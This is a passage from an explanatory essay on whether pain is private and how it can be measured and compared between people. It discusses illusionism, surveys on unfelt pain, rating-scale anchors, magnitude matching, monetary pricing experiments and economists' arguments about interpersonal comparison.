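Djordjevic and Saab (2024) use this argument to separate the idea that pain is subjective from the idea that it is private, which doctors often confuse. They argue that pain is subjective because it depends on a conscious person and on that person's history and expectations, but that other people can still know and understand it. Someone with long-standing, stable angina may feel chest pain very differently from someone who has never had it and thinks they are dying. The pain is personal, but a doctor who knows both patients' histories can understand the difference.

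Djordjevic and Saab also suggest that children learn what counts as pain from how adults respond. In one study they cite, boys aged three to six who had just had an operation could not distinguish pain from nausea, fear and anxiety. When a mother kisses her child's scraped knee, she may be teaching the child to pay attention to the sting and ignore the racing heart. Djordjevic and Saab admit that this idea is speculative. If correct, it would explain how people come to use the word "pain" in similar ways, but it would not show whether the sting feels equally bad to each of them.

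Djordjevic and Saab's most ambitious argument is that if pain were private, we couldn't even think about someone else's. To judge that a crying child feels something like my pain, I would have to compare the two, and I can't observe hers. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Without looking inside an unopened tin, I can understand the claim that it contains the same kind of beans as an open one. Djordjevic and Saab could reply that I know what it would be to open the tin. But we also understand claims about how many electrons there are, although nobody could count them. A better conclusion is that if pain were private, we would have no reason to believe anything about the child's pain, which would still be a serious problem for a doctor.

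They are equally critical of "pain meters" that would replace the patient's report, because a doctor who relied on one could treat a pain that the patient doesn't have. They add that if pain were just certain chemicals, a test tube full of them would be in pain.

The test tube is a good objection to a crude theory but not to functionalism, because chemicals in a tube don't play the role of pain. Djordjevic and Saab also call it absurd that a computer replica of the brain's pain pathways could be in pain. A functionalist would say that whether the replica could be in pain depends on what it does, and anyone who accepts that the Martian is in pain can't rule out the replica's pain because of what the replica is made of.

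They propose treating the patient's account as the "ground truth" and supplementing it with biological measures. This is sensible in a clinic, but it doesn't fit easily with their objection to giving patients the last word. If other people can have good evidence about a patient's pain, that evidence should sometimes count against what the patient says.

### Is the private quality an illusion?

Illusionists go further and deny that pain has a private felt quality. Keith Frankish, a British philosopher who popularized the name, argues that introspection misrepresents our experiences. When you attend to a toothache, your brain represents it as having a simple, indescribable quality that only you can know. In his view, there is only a complicated set of reactions, including attention, distress, memories and the urge to make it stop.

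Illusionists accept that people feel pain, that toothaches are real and that dentists should treat them. They deny only that a toothache has a further property, beyond everything it does, that science can't study. If they are right, we were wrong to assume that Kripke's case of C-fibre firing without pain is possible, and a complete account of a bat's reactions would leave out nothing about its experience.

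The obvious objection to illusionism, the view that pain only seems to have a felt quality, is based on Kripke's point about heat and pain. An illusion requires a difference between how things seem and how they are, but if I seem to be in pain, I am in pain. Illusionists reply that "seem" has two meanings here. If seeming to be in pain means having the felt quality, the objection assumes that the quality exists, which they deny. If it means being strongly disposed to judge that the quality is there, a brain could have that disposition without the quality.

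The reply is consistent, but accepting it means believing that the most obvious thing about a severe burn is a mistake. Illusionists still have to explain why brains make this mistake so persistently. Someone who rejects illusionism could still accept the weaker claim that introspection is unreliable about the finer details of pain, which would be enough to cast doubt on a patient's precise pain rating.

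### What ordinary people mean by "pain"

Kripke's argument relies on a very close connection between pain and feeling, which many philosophers treat as common sense. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that pain "when it is not felt, has no existence". More recently, the philosopher Christopher Hill imagined a wounded soldier who has a severe pain without being aware of it, and reported that everyone he asked thought the idea absurd.

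Reuter and Sytsma (2018), in *Unfelt pain*, asked a lot more people. In 17 studies with over 1,600 native English speakers, they found that most people think pains can exist unfelt:

| Case | People | Said there was an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| An injured patient absorbed in a book or film | 31 | 90% |
| A burnt hand after a painkiller | 67 | 67% |
| George Orwell's wounded arm, before it began to hurt | 47 | 83% |
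| A soldier who feels nothing and dies of his wound | 97 | 67% |

On this evidence, most people would say that Beecher's soldiers who reported no pain had pains they didn't feel. Reuter and Sytsma tentatively conclude that people think of pain as a state of the injured body part, which we feel the way we see a colour.

Some of the answers may depend on the wording. When Reuter and Sytsma asked a different group whether all, most, some or no pains are felt, "all" was the most popular answer, at 46%. Someone who says there is still "a pain" in a numbed hand may just mean that the hand has something wrong with it that will hurt later.

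Salomons, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Is Pain “All in your Mind”?*, first got similar results with cases like these, then got the opposite results with new ones. They scored answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that people treated pain as purely mental. One new case was Maya, a skater who badly injures her wrist but says it never hurt. People mostly denied that she had pain, with an average score of 5.8, although her case is very close to that of the dying soldier, where people gave the opposite answer.

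Two stories about conjoined twins show the same inconsistency. In one, twins who share a leg kick a rock and both shout "Ouch!" People tended to say that the twins felt one and the same pain, as if the pain were in the leg. In the other, only one twin says that it hurts. People tended to say that the other twin had no pain (average score 6.4), even though the twins share the leg.

In a pilot study with 69 people, Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021, *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*) found that the same people can agree both that "All pains hurt" and that a pain is still there when someone is too distracted to notice it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.3 with the first claim and about 5.5 with the second. The claims are consistent only if "All pains hurt" means that all pains hurt at some point. Borg and colleagues think that people have several ideas of pain and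 use whichever one the situation suggests. Alternatively, the word "pain" may have more than one meaning.

A few philosophers think the bodily idea is correct. Olivier Massin, in *Bad by Nature*, argues that a pain is an episode in a person's body that is bad for that person in a particular way. This fits how we talk about a pain in the knee. Massin also uses this view to explain why pain seems private. He says that when Julie is in pain, the episode is bad for her in a way that it isn't for Paul, so only she has direct access to its badness. Phantom pain is a serious difficulty for any such view, since someone can have agonising pain in a foot that no longer exists.

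The surveys do not refute Kripke. Even if "pain" sometimes means the state of a leg, he could restate his argument in terms of the feeling of pain, which clearly can't exist unfelt. But philosophers can no longer assume that everyone shares their concept of pain.

The results also matter for pain scores. A doctor who asks a patient to rate "your pain" wants to know how it feels, but a patient who thinks of pain as something in the knee may instead rate how damaged the knee seems. Asking "How much does it hurt right now?" would probably reduce this risk, although none of these studies tested that wording.

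### What each view would have an instrument measure

Nahmias suggests studying a "stoic subject", a woman whose brain activity indicates severe pain although she reports only mild pain. Suppose that her scan looks like those of people who report an 8, but she says 2, sleeps well and doesn't want a painkiller. The theories disagree about what an ideal instrument should measure and about what to say of her:

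| View | What to measure | How much pain the stoic is in |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | The brain activity that is pain | A lot, if her activity really is of that kind |
| Functionalism | What her state does | Not much, if it hardly bothers or distracts her |
| Lewis's mixed view | The state that plays the role of pain in people like her | A lot if she belongs with humans in general, less if she belongs with other stoics |
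| Dualism with laws | Brain activity, as a sign of the feeling | A lot, if the usual law holds for her |
| Djordjevic and Saab | Her own account, supplemented by biological signs | Probably a 2, but the scan is a reason to ask her more |
| Illusionism | Her reactions, including what she judges about her pain | As much as her reactions indicate, with no further fact about a private quality |
| Pain as a bodily episode | The state of the body part and how bad it is for her | The scan alone can't tell us |

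Researchers can start measuring pain before they know which view is right, as they did with temperature, but they still depend on what people say, want and do. So even an identity theorist would want to know why the stoic sleeps well. Her brain activity may not be the kind that is pain, or something else in her brain may be stopping severe pain from having its usual effects.

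## Matching pain to light and to money

The stoic who rates her pain at 2 may feel less pain than other people with similar scans, or she may use lower numbers. We can't tell which from her rating alone. Researchers who want to compare people have therefore asked them to judge their pain against the same reference, such as a bright light or a sum of money.

### What people put at the top of the scale

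On the usual scale, a 7 means seven-tenths of the way to "the worst pain imaginable", and people imagine different things. Suppose Hana thinks of childbirth and Joe thinks of a broken arm, and childbirth would hurt twice as much as the broken arm. Hana would then give a 3 to a pain that Joe rates at 6. If they both say 6, Hana's pain is twice as bad as Joe's.

*Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain Patients* (Griffin, Antoniak and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 149 patients at a New York pain clinic. The patients named events that would hurt less than, as much as, or more than their back pain, and scored each event from 0 to 10. The most common score among the 797 examples analysed was 10, which patients gave to being burned alive, childbirth, the loss of a dog, and hitting a shin on a bar. Scores for a muscle cramp ranged from 1 to 10.

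Seven of the patients rated their back pain at 10, although they were well enough to come to an outpatient clinic. Two of the seven then named pains that would be worse and scored them above 10. One scored a cracked tooth at 13 and childbirth at 14.

Some of this variation may be real, since one person's cramp can hurt much more than another's. But the patients' examples sometimes suggest a different ranking from their scores. One patient rated their back pain 7 and an hour-old paper cut 7 as well. Another rated their back pain 6 and a burn from a curling iron 2. Most people would guess the second patient had worse back pain.

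Childbirth shows how the top of the scale can move. The back-pain patients who mentioned it almost always scored it at 10. In a survey reported in Patient Care Online's *cluster headache pain and symptomatology*, people with cluster headache, a condition that causes attacks of extreme pain around one eye, gave labour an average of 7.2 and their headaches 9.7. They may have rated labour lower to leave room for something worse. The two groups' labour scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because the back-pain patients chose their own examples, and women who had an easy labour may have chosen something else.

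Researchers also word the top of the scale in different ways. The review *Chronic Pain Assessments in Children and Adolescents* found 16 wordings, from "a lot of pain" to "worst pain imaginable". Patients don't always follow the wording. In *Preference for Different Anchor Descriptors on Visual Analogue Scales among Japanese Patients*, people with chronic pain liked "imaginable" less than the alternatives, and some said they had remembered a real pain instead of imagining one, so the top of their scale depends on pain they have already had.

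In *Why Are There So Many Ways to Measure Pain?*, Grol-Prokopczyk analysed 79 studies of back pain and interviewed 20 experts. She found that researchers widely accept that ratings aren't comparable between people, but treat this as tolerable measurement error. That is reasonable in a large randomised trial, where such differences roughly cancel out, but not when comparing groups that have had different experiences. If people with a painful illness can imagine worse pains than healthy people can, their ratings will understate their pain.

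### The same light for everyone

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk and her colleagues use a method called magnitude matching, in which people rate both their pain and something unrelated, such as a bright light. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* gives the example of a patient with fibromyalgia and a child with a scraped knee who both rate their pain at 7. When they rate their pain relative to the light, the patient might stay at 7 while the child drops to 3.

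The calculation is simple. Suppose Hana and Joe both rate their pain at 7, and then use the same numbers to rate how strong the same light seems:

| | Hana | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the pain | 7 | 7 |
| Rating of the light | 3.5 | 7 |
| Pain ÷ light | 2 | 1 |

If the light seems equally strong to both of them, Hana's pain is twice as strong as Joe's. The "twice" requires their ratings to form a ratio scale. Concluding only that Hana's pain is stronger doesn't, because hers is stronger than the light and Joe's is only as strong as the light.

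This depends on the light seeming equally strong to both. If it seems twice as strong to Joe as to Hana, then his pain, which matches the light, is as strong as hers. In general, the ratio of Hana's pain to Joe's is 2 times the ratio of how strong the light seems to her to how strong it seems to him. Nobody can observe that second ratio directly, so the method replaces an assumption about pain with an assumption about light.

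The new assumption is often easier to believe, because there is no obvious reason why a scraped knee would change how bright a lamp looks. But it fails for some patients, because many people with migraine find ordinary light hard to bear. Light can also cause pain. *Assessment of light sensitivity using the Ocular Photosensitivity Analyzer* describes tests in which healthy volunteers looked at increasingly bright light until it became uncomfortable and then painful. If Hana had migraine and the light seemed twice as strong to her as to Joe, her pain would be four times as strong as his, and the table would understate it.

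Researchers can check the assumption by adding a second standard, such as a tone. If people with migraine are more sensitive to light but not to sound, comparisons with the light and the tone will give different results, showing that at least one standard is unsuitable. Agreement between the two supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because someone who experiences every sensation more strongly would still rate pain, light and sound in the usual proportions, and the method would not detect the difference.

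In *Communication of pain intensity and unpleasantness through magnitude ratings*, Nahman-Averbuch, Hughes and colleagues (2021) used a similar approach to compare men with women. They had 46 people rate painful heat, tones of 68 to 80 decibels, and squares in eight shades from white to black. Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly on any of them, so the squares and tones look like fair standards for comparing the sexes, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. People also gave higher ratings when they spoke a number than when they moved a slider. This happened with heat, sound and shades of grey, so it seems to reflect how people use numbers rather than something about pain.

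Magnitude matching works better for groups than for individuals because, in a group of a hundred people, those who are unusually sensitive to light will partly balance those who are unusually insensitive. This balancing doesn't happen when the comparison is only between Hana and Joe. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports*, Bartoshuk herself accepts that researchers are unlikely ever to find a perfect standard.

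### A scale for every kind of sensation

It would be inconvenient to bring a lamp to every bedside, so Bartoshuk and others developed a scale with the comparison built in. The general labeled magnitude scale (gLMS) is a line whose top is "the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind", not just the strongest pain. *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function* gives the positions of the words along it, shown here from the top down:

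| Label | Position |
|---|---|
| Strongest imaginable sensation of any kind | 100 |
| Very strong | 52 |
| Strong | 35 |
| Moderate | 17 |
| Weak | 6 |
| Barely detectable | 1.5 |
| No sensation | 0 |

People see only the words, and the researcher reads off the numbers afterwards. The words are spaced unevenly to reflect how people use them, with "strong" about twice as far up as "moderate". Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2004) explain in *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* that these relative distances stay much the same whatever people are describing, but the strength that a word stands for does not. Similarly, "big" means larger than "medium" for both dogs and houses, but a big dog is much smaller than a medium house. If Hana and Joe have different ranges of pain in mind, their "strong" pains can differ too. Asking them both to think of every kind of sensation is meant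 to give them the same range.

The gLMS also leaves patients more room to report that their pain has got worse. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which 80 patients at a pain clinic averaged 6.13 out of 10 on the visual analogue scale but only 4.35 on the gLMS. They rated the same pain lower on the gLMS because they were comparing it with a higher maximum.

The gLMS has a problem similar to the one with the light. *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale with the Hedonic 9-Point*, which is about liking and disliking food, says that comparisons between groups are valid only if the extreme experiences people have in mind are unrelated to food. That is easy to accept, since few people would name a meal as the most intense experience of their lives, but the equivalent condition for pain is much harder to accept. When people try to imagine the strongest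 sensation of any kind, many of them presumably think of a terrible pain, and for them the top of the gLMS is the worst pain imaginable.

### A price for the pain

Money is a more familiar standard than light. In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2025), Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues tested it as a measure of pain in three preregistered experiments in Zurich with 330 healthy volunteers. Each person felt one painful stimulus on the forearm, rated it on the 0 to 10 scale, the visual analogue scale and the gLMS, and then answered questions about feeling it again for money.

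In every question, volunteers chose between 10 Swiss francs without pain and a different sum with the same pain again. Suppose a volunteer turns down 12.50, 15 and 17.50 francs with the pain, but accepts 20. The researchers subtract the 10 francs she could have had without pain, so her price for the pain is 10 francs. Because the offers rise in steps of 2.50, her true price could be anywhere between 7.50 and 10.

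At the end, a computer picked one of each volunteer's choices at random, and the volunteer received whatever they had chosen, including any pain. This gave volunteers a reason to answer honestly. For example, a volunteer might have preferred 20 francs with pain to 10 francs without it. If she had exaggerated and refused everything below 30 francs, and the computer had picked the 20-franc question, she would have received the 10 francs without pain instead.

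In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided the volunteers into a group that should feel more pain and a group that should feel less. They used stronger or weaker electric shocks in the first experiment, and heat of 50 °C or 48 °C in the second. In the third, everyone felt 50 °C, but half had a numbing cream on their skin and half had a placebo cream. The researchers then calculated an effect size for each measure, which shows how far apart the two groups' answers were compared with the spread within each group:

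| Measure | Electric shocks | Heat | Numbing cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, questions in a list | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| Price, questions one at a time | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 0 to 10 scale | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| gLMS | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.52 |

Prices separated the groups far better than ratings did. In the heat experiment, people who felt 48 °C asked for an average of 4.53 francs on the list, and people who felt 50 °C asked for 18.11. Their numerical ratings averaged 39 and 54 out of 100.

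In the cream experiment, people with the numbing cream rated their pain higher than people with the placebo (67 against 56), the opposite of what a painkiller should do, but asked for only a quarter as much money. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that people expected a real painkiller to remove the pain completely. About 96% of those who had the numbing cream thought they had the placebo, and this may have led them to give a high rating. If so, the belief affected their ratings but not their choices, which favours money as a measure. The belief probably didn't make the heat feel worse, since that should also have raised the amount they asked for.

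The gLMS result for electric shocks deserves less weight. In that experiment, people who gave higher numbers on the 0 to 10 scale tended to give lower ones on the gLMS (a correlation of −0.42), while in the heat experiment the two scales agreed closely (0.82). Something probably went wrong with the gLMS in the shock experiment, perhaps because volunteers misunderstood it.

### Do equal prices mean equal pains?

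These results show that prices are a good way to tell which of two stimuli a group of people received. A thermometer on the arm would have separated 48 °C from 50 °C perfectly, but it would not have measured anyone's pain. To compare Hana's pain with Joe's, we need to know that they feel the same pain when they ask for the same price, and no experiment of this design can show that.

There is some reason to doubt that the prices measure pain well. Among people who felt 48 °C, the list prices ranged from 2.50 to 10 francs, while the numerical ratings ranged from 5 to 100. If the same heat really hurts some people much more than others, as Hoeppli and colleagues think, a good measure of pain should preserve those differences, and the prices seem to have lost many of them. A sceptic about ratings could reply that the differences were mostly in how people used the numbers, and that using money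 removed them. Or the prices may have been close together because the volunteers shared a rough idea of what is fair payment for a mild burn and for a nasty one.

Other results from the same experiments don't settle this. The temperature at which heat started to hurt a volunteer was almost unrelated to that volunteer's price (a correlation of 0.02), but pain thresholds are a poor guide to how bad stronger pain feels. List prices were only weakly related to numerical ratings, with correlations of 0.18, 0.32 and −0.15 in the three experiments. Either prices or ratings (or both) are a poor measure of how much an individual hurts, or the two measure different things.

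The value of money has the same role here as the brightness of the light. Suppose a student and a surgeon feel the same pain. The student would accept 10 francs to feel it again, because that pays for lunch, but the surgeon would want at least 100. Judged by these prices, the surgeon's pain would seem ten times as bad. A hospital that ranked patients this way would systematically underestimate the pain of the poor.

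Garagnani and colleagues say that they controlled for income and that it played no role in their results. But they used income to help predict which group a volunteer was in, and random assignment should already have made income useless for that. The correlation between income and price is more relevant. It was close to zero in the heat and cream experiments and −0.21 for electric shocks, so people with higher incomes asked for slightly less for shocks, the opposite of what the surgeon example suggests. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the volunteers were students and many reported no income, though some of them may have had rich parents.

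People's attitudes to pain also affect how much money they ask for to endure it. Dora, the masochist who refused to have the laser switched off, might ask for nothing, and so might a patient with asymbolia who says that the pinprick hurts. Garagnani and colleagues accept that their method measures how much people want to avoid a pain. This makes it a better candidate for a measure of unpleasantness than of intensity, especially if Heathwood's desire theory is right. But a volunteer who wants to look tough might accept a low price for a pain that he hates.

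The price people put on pain may also depend on the other amounts on offer. *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which healthy people chose between avoiding pain and earning money. Their choices depended heavily on the range of rewards available, which wouldn't happen if each person put a fixed price on each pain. In the Zurich experiments, everyone saw the same offers, which helps when comparing the groups. But 18 francs is not a fixed property of 50 °C heat, and a list that went up to 500 francs might have produced a higher figure.

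Carlos Alós-Ferrer, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* that "different people still will put a different price on the same pain". He recommends the method for drug trials, where random assignment balances those differences. If the results hold for patients, a trial could detect a painkiller's effect with far fewer people. But the volunteers were healthy and felt moderate pain for only a few seconds, and it would be neither ethical nor practical to offer cancer patients money to feel their pain again.

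### How bad are the worst pains?

Even a shared standard might not be enough if the 0 to 10 scale gives similarly high ratings to pains of very different intensity. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) argues that it does. "Valence" is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and the hypothesis is that the most intense pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. A scale on which 10 meant ten times the intensity of 1 could not represent that range.

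They surveyed people online and kept 97 serious responses. Respondents recalled the two most painful experiences of their lives, rated each from 0 to 10, and said how many times worse the most painful one had been. The median answer was "2 times", but the median ratings were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of only 1.2. Among the 65 people whose answers were clear enough to compare, 86% gave a larger ratio than their own ratings implied.

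Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the pain scale has a "kink". People may use it fairly evenly for everyday pains, up to about 8 or 9, and then have to fit all extreme pains into the little that is left.

The hundredfold range is a much bigger extrapolation. If each pain were twice as bad as the next one down, it would take almost seven doublings to get from the mildest to the worst. The survey covered only people's two worst pains, so it doesn't show that there are seven such steps below them, or that people can judge how many times worse one remembered pain was than another. Twelve of the 77 people with otherwise usable answers about pain rated their second worst pain higher than their worst.

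Birnbaum (1980) gives an older reason to be suspicious of "how many times" questions. The study compared people's answers when asked for ratios between sensations with their answers when asked for differences. The results favoured the theory that people judge a difference in both cases and, when asked for a ratio, convert that difference into a number that grows exponentially with it. Suppose someone calls a pain "twice as bad" as another when it is 2 points higher on an evenly spaced scale. On this theory, they would call it "four times as bad" if it were 4 points higher and "32 times as bad" if it were 10 points higher. Their answers would suggest an enormous range even though the steps on the underlying scale were equal.

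Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations in which people recalled experiences drawn from either a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of extreme values. The lognormal simulations matched the survey answers better. But this adds little evidence, because a few answers of "50 times worse" would produce a long tail whether people had felt such a difference or were exaggerating.

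Their other evidence includes two pain scales on which, according to their inventors, each added point multiplies the intensity of the pain. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as a 5. On Justin Schmidt's index of insect stings, every point is supposed to multiply the pain by ten. The inventors based these rules on experience rather than measurement, and the rules differ in how much each point multiplies the pain. Under the KIP rule, a cluster headache rated 9.7 would be about three times as bad as labour rated 7.2. On an ordinary ratio scale, it would be only 1.3 times as bad. *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, from the Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, also treats patients' descriptions of these attacks as support for the hypothesis. The descriptions are good evidence that the pain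 is terrible, but not of how many times worse it is than other pains.

It is also unclear how radical the hypothesis is, because the ratio of the worst pain to the mildest depends on what counts as the mildest. If that is a pain someone barely notices, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. On the gLMS, the top of the scale is already 67 times as high as "barely detectable".

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use a thought experiment to try to show that the range isn't arbitrary. A person starts with no pain, and the pain is increased until they just notice a difference, which counts as one step. This is repeated until they can't notice any further increase. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy take more steps to mean a wider range, but the count measures intensity only if each step adds the same amount of pain. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that extreme pain could get worse without the person being able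 to tell. If that is right, the steps near the top are bigger, and counting them would not measure the range.

The kink is much more plausible than the factor of 100. It fits Kersten and colleagues' finding that the visual analogue scale is compressed near its ends. And the back-pain patient who wrote 13 and 14 on a scale that stops at 10 clearly needed higher numbers than the scale allowed.

A kink in the pain scale would change which treatments look best. Suppose one drug lowers a patient's pain from 10 to 8 and another lowers a different patient's pain from 6 to 2. On the raw scores, the second drug did twice as much good. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend checking whether such a conclusion would hold if the stretch from 8 to 10 covered as much pain as the stretch from 0 to 8. Each point above 8 would then be worth four points below it, so the first drug would have removed the equivalent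 of 8 lower points and the second only 4. Two patients who both say 10 could also differ more in pain than a patient who says 2 and a patient who says 7.

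## Two patients who both rate their pain seven

A bright light or a sum of money helps to compare two people's pain only if it means the same to both of them. Suppose Nora has a burning nerve pain in her foot, Paul has a dull ache in his back, and both rate their pain 7 out of 10. A nurse who knows them both says that Nora's pain is worse. Some economists and philosophers doubt that she could be right about this, although she could be right about who sleeps badly or who asks for more tablets.

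Rossi points out in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* that we should decide what to compare before asking whether we can compare it. The nurse is comparing how bad the two pains feel, not how damaged the foot and the back are. Most of the arguments about comparing people come from economics and concern "utility", or how well off a person is, but they apply equally to how badly off someone is because of pain.

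### Doubling everything

The English economist William Stanley Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that nobody could ever find out if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion. He concluded that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible" (quoted in List, 2002, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", because nobody can look into someone else's mind.

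Some numbers show how this works. The table measures feelings in imaginary units that nobody can observe, and its middle column doubles everything Nora feels:

| | Nora | Nora, doubled | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain now | 70 | 140 | 105 |
| Worst pain they can imagine | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| **Rating out of 10** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| How bright a lamp seems | 35 | 70 | 52.5 |
| **Pain ÷ lamp** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
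| Pleasure from one extra franc | 3.5 | 7 | 5.25 |
| **Price for feeling the pain again** | 20 francs | 20 francs | 20 francs |

Paul's pain is worse than Nora's if the first column is correct, but less bad than hers if the second is. We can observe only the rows in bold, which are the same in every column. Choices between gambles don't show which column is correct either. Suppose Nora is indifferent between a certain pain of 35 units and a coin toss between 70 and nothing. If all her pains were twice as intense, she would be indifferent between 70 and a coin toss between 140 and nothing, which is the same choice.

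The doubling is undetectable only if it covers everything Nora feels. If only her pain doubled, she would rate it at four times the lamp's brightness and ask for 40 francs. Most things that might make one person hurt more than another, such as an inflamed nerve, don't change how bright a lamp seems, so the argument doesn't show that we could never detect the differences they cause.

List finds that we could not detect the doubling even if we also knew everything about people's faces, heartbeats and brain activity. Suppose Nora's heart speeds up by 14 beats a minute when her foot hurts. That could be one extra beat for every 5 units of pain, if her pain is 70, or one for every 10, if it is 140. To rule out the second possibility, we would have to assume that pain affects Nora's heart at the same rate as other people's.

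### Meaningless, unknowable or uncertain

Someone who accepts all this could still draw any of three conclusions about the sentence "Nora's pain is worse than Paul's." It might mean nothing, it might be true or false without anyone being able to know which, or we might be able to know, with some risk of error.

List separates the first two conclusions. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence fits both it and a rival claim, and indeterminate if there is also no fact about which is true. The doubling argument shows at most that the comparison is underdetermined. To conclude that it is meaningless, the sceptic also needs a principle, such as that untestable claims have no meaning. According to Klocksiem's *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain* (2009), Otto Neurath, a philosopher strongly committed to testability, thought that such comparisons do not always make sense.

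The principle that untestable claims are meaningless would rule out too much. Suppose that on Monday night all of Nora's feelings doubled in intensity, along with her memories of earlier feelings. On Tuesday she would still rate her pain 7 and insist that nothing had changed. On this principle, there is no fact about whether her pain got worse overnight. But the sceptic meant to object only to comparisons between people, and most sceptics accept that one person's pain can be worse on Tuesday than on Monday.

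A sceptic could reply that Nora's memory is normally good evidence of her pain on Monday, whereas nobody remembers both her pain and Paul's. That is true, but this lack of evidence supports the conclusion that we can't know whose pain is worse, not that the question has no answer.

List himself thinks comparisons can be possible even if the evidence doesn't settle them. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought no evidence about the speaker's behaviour could decide between them. We translate it as "rabbit" anyway, because that is simpler and is how people translate. Similarly, we could adopt the simplest way of assigning feelings to Nora and Paul.

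This works well if there is no fact about whose pain is worse, because then a convention can't be wrong. If there is such a fact, a simple convention might get it wrong, and Nora would suffer as a result.

### Harsanyi's argument from similarity

The economist John Harsanyi thought we can compare what two people feel, though not with certainty. In 1955 he called the idea of a hidden difference in feeling between two people who are alike in every observable way "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". If Nora and Paul had similar bodies and injuries and behaved similarly, the best explanation would be that they felt similar pain.

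Real people differ, and Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, allows for this by writing a person's utility as V(A, R). A is the person's situation, and R is the personal characteristics that come from their genes, education and experience. V stands for the psychological laws that connect A and R to what the person feels, and it is the same for everyone. For Nora, A would include the injury to her foot, and R would include how sensitive her nerves are and what earlier illnesses have taught her to fear. If we knew V, we could work out how bad her pain is and how bad Paul's is.

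Harsanyi admits we know very little about V. We have to use our own rough estimates, and we should expect to make mistakes, especially about people with very different backgrounds from ours. But he points out that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful.

The weakness is that V is the same for everyone only because Harsanyi puts every difference between people into R, so a sceptic can add "feels everything twice as strongly" to Nora's list. Harsanyi would call that gratuitous, but the philosopher Donald Davidson, whom List quotes, answered that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all" about how two people's feelings compare. We need to suppose that Nora is in pain to explain why she limps, and that she minds the pain more than the side effects to explain why she takes the tablets. Nothing she does requires us to suppose that her pain is as bad as Paul's, or worse.

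Davidson is right that the comparison doesn't help explain what Nora does. But if her feelings depend on her brain, something would have to cause the doubling. We expect two light bulbs of the same model to be equally bright on the same current, and would want an explanation if one were twice as bright. The sceptic can reply that we expect this only because people have measured a lot of bulbs, and nobody has measured pains in this way. This is fair, but the idea that similar causes have similar effects is also our main reason for thinking that Paul feels anything. Someone who accepts that idea as a reason to think he is in pain needs to explain why they reject it when judging how strong the pain is.

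So a uniform doubling is unlikely between two very similar people. The argument is weaker against smaller differences, because we don't know which features of the brain matter or how much. Hoeppli and colleagues' volunteers rated the same heat anywhere from almost 0 to 10, so a similar body and a similar stimulus don't guarantee similar ratings.

Behaviour can help us compare their pain. According to Klocksiem, the philosopher Ilmar Waldner suggested that, other things being equal, someone who decides quickly has a stronger preference than someone who hesitates. If Nora swallows a painkiller at once and Paul thinks about it for an hour, perhaps her pain is worse. Klocksiem objects that we never know whether other things are equal, and that any behaviour fits many states of mind. Paul, for example, may have hesitated because he was afraid of becoming addicted.

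This is a good objection to relying on one sign, but Klocksiem goes too far when he calls such observations useless. Suppose Nora also wakes four times a night, has stopped playing the piano and has left a job she loved, while Paul sleeps well and still goes to work. Each of these differences could have a separate explanation, but it is more likely that her pain is worse. So the nurse has a reason for her judgment, though she could still be wrong.

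Harsanyi thinks unusual experiences are much harder to compare between people. He imagines people who claim to greatly enjoy a very obscure kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, and admits he may be unable to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. He is more confident about the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, which presumably include back pain. A nurse who has never had nerve pain may find it harder to judge a patient's, much as Harsanyi has trouble judging other people's enjoyment of the art.

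### An answer that nobody can find

Klocksiem is much more pessimistic than Harsanyi about our ability to compare people, but he doesn't think this affects whether a comparison can be true. He considers an argument that pain is not a measurable quantity if we can't reliably compare it between people. He replies that if we can measure something in practice, it is a quantity, but that something can be a quantity even if we can't measure it.

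He gives an example from his own life. At 16 he was recovering from an operation to remove an infected part of his skull, and was sure he had never felt such intense pain. At 22 he had four wisdom teeth taken out and was sure of the same thing. By his thirties he could no longer tell which had been worse. It would be strange to conclude from his forgetting that neither pain was worse and that they weren't equal either.

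Klocksiem thinks pleasure and pain are attitudes rather than feelings, but his reply is at least as plausible if unpleasantness is a felt quality. If Nora's pain and Paul's pain each feel bad to some degree, then either one is worse or they are equally bad, although the answer may be vague if they are close.

The sceptic can answer that this assumes the two degrees belong to one scale. Most physicists now think that objects move only relative to each other, and that there is no fact about how fast the whole solar system is moving through space itself. People once thought there was such a fact, but giving everything the same extra speed would change nothing we could observe. Similarly, perhaps Nora's pain is worse or milder only relative to her other feelings.

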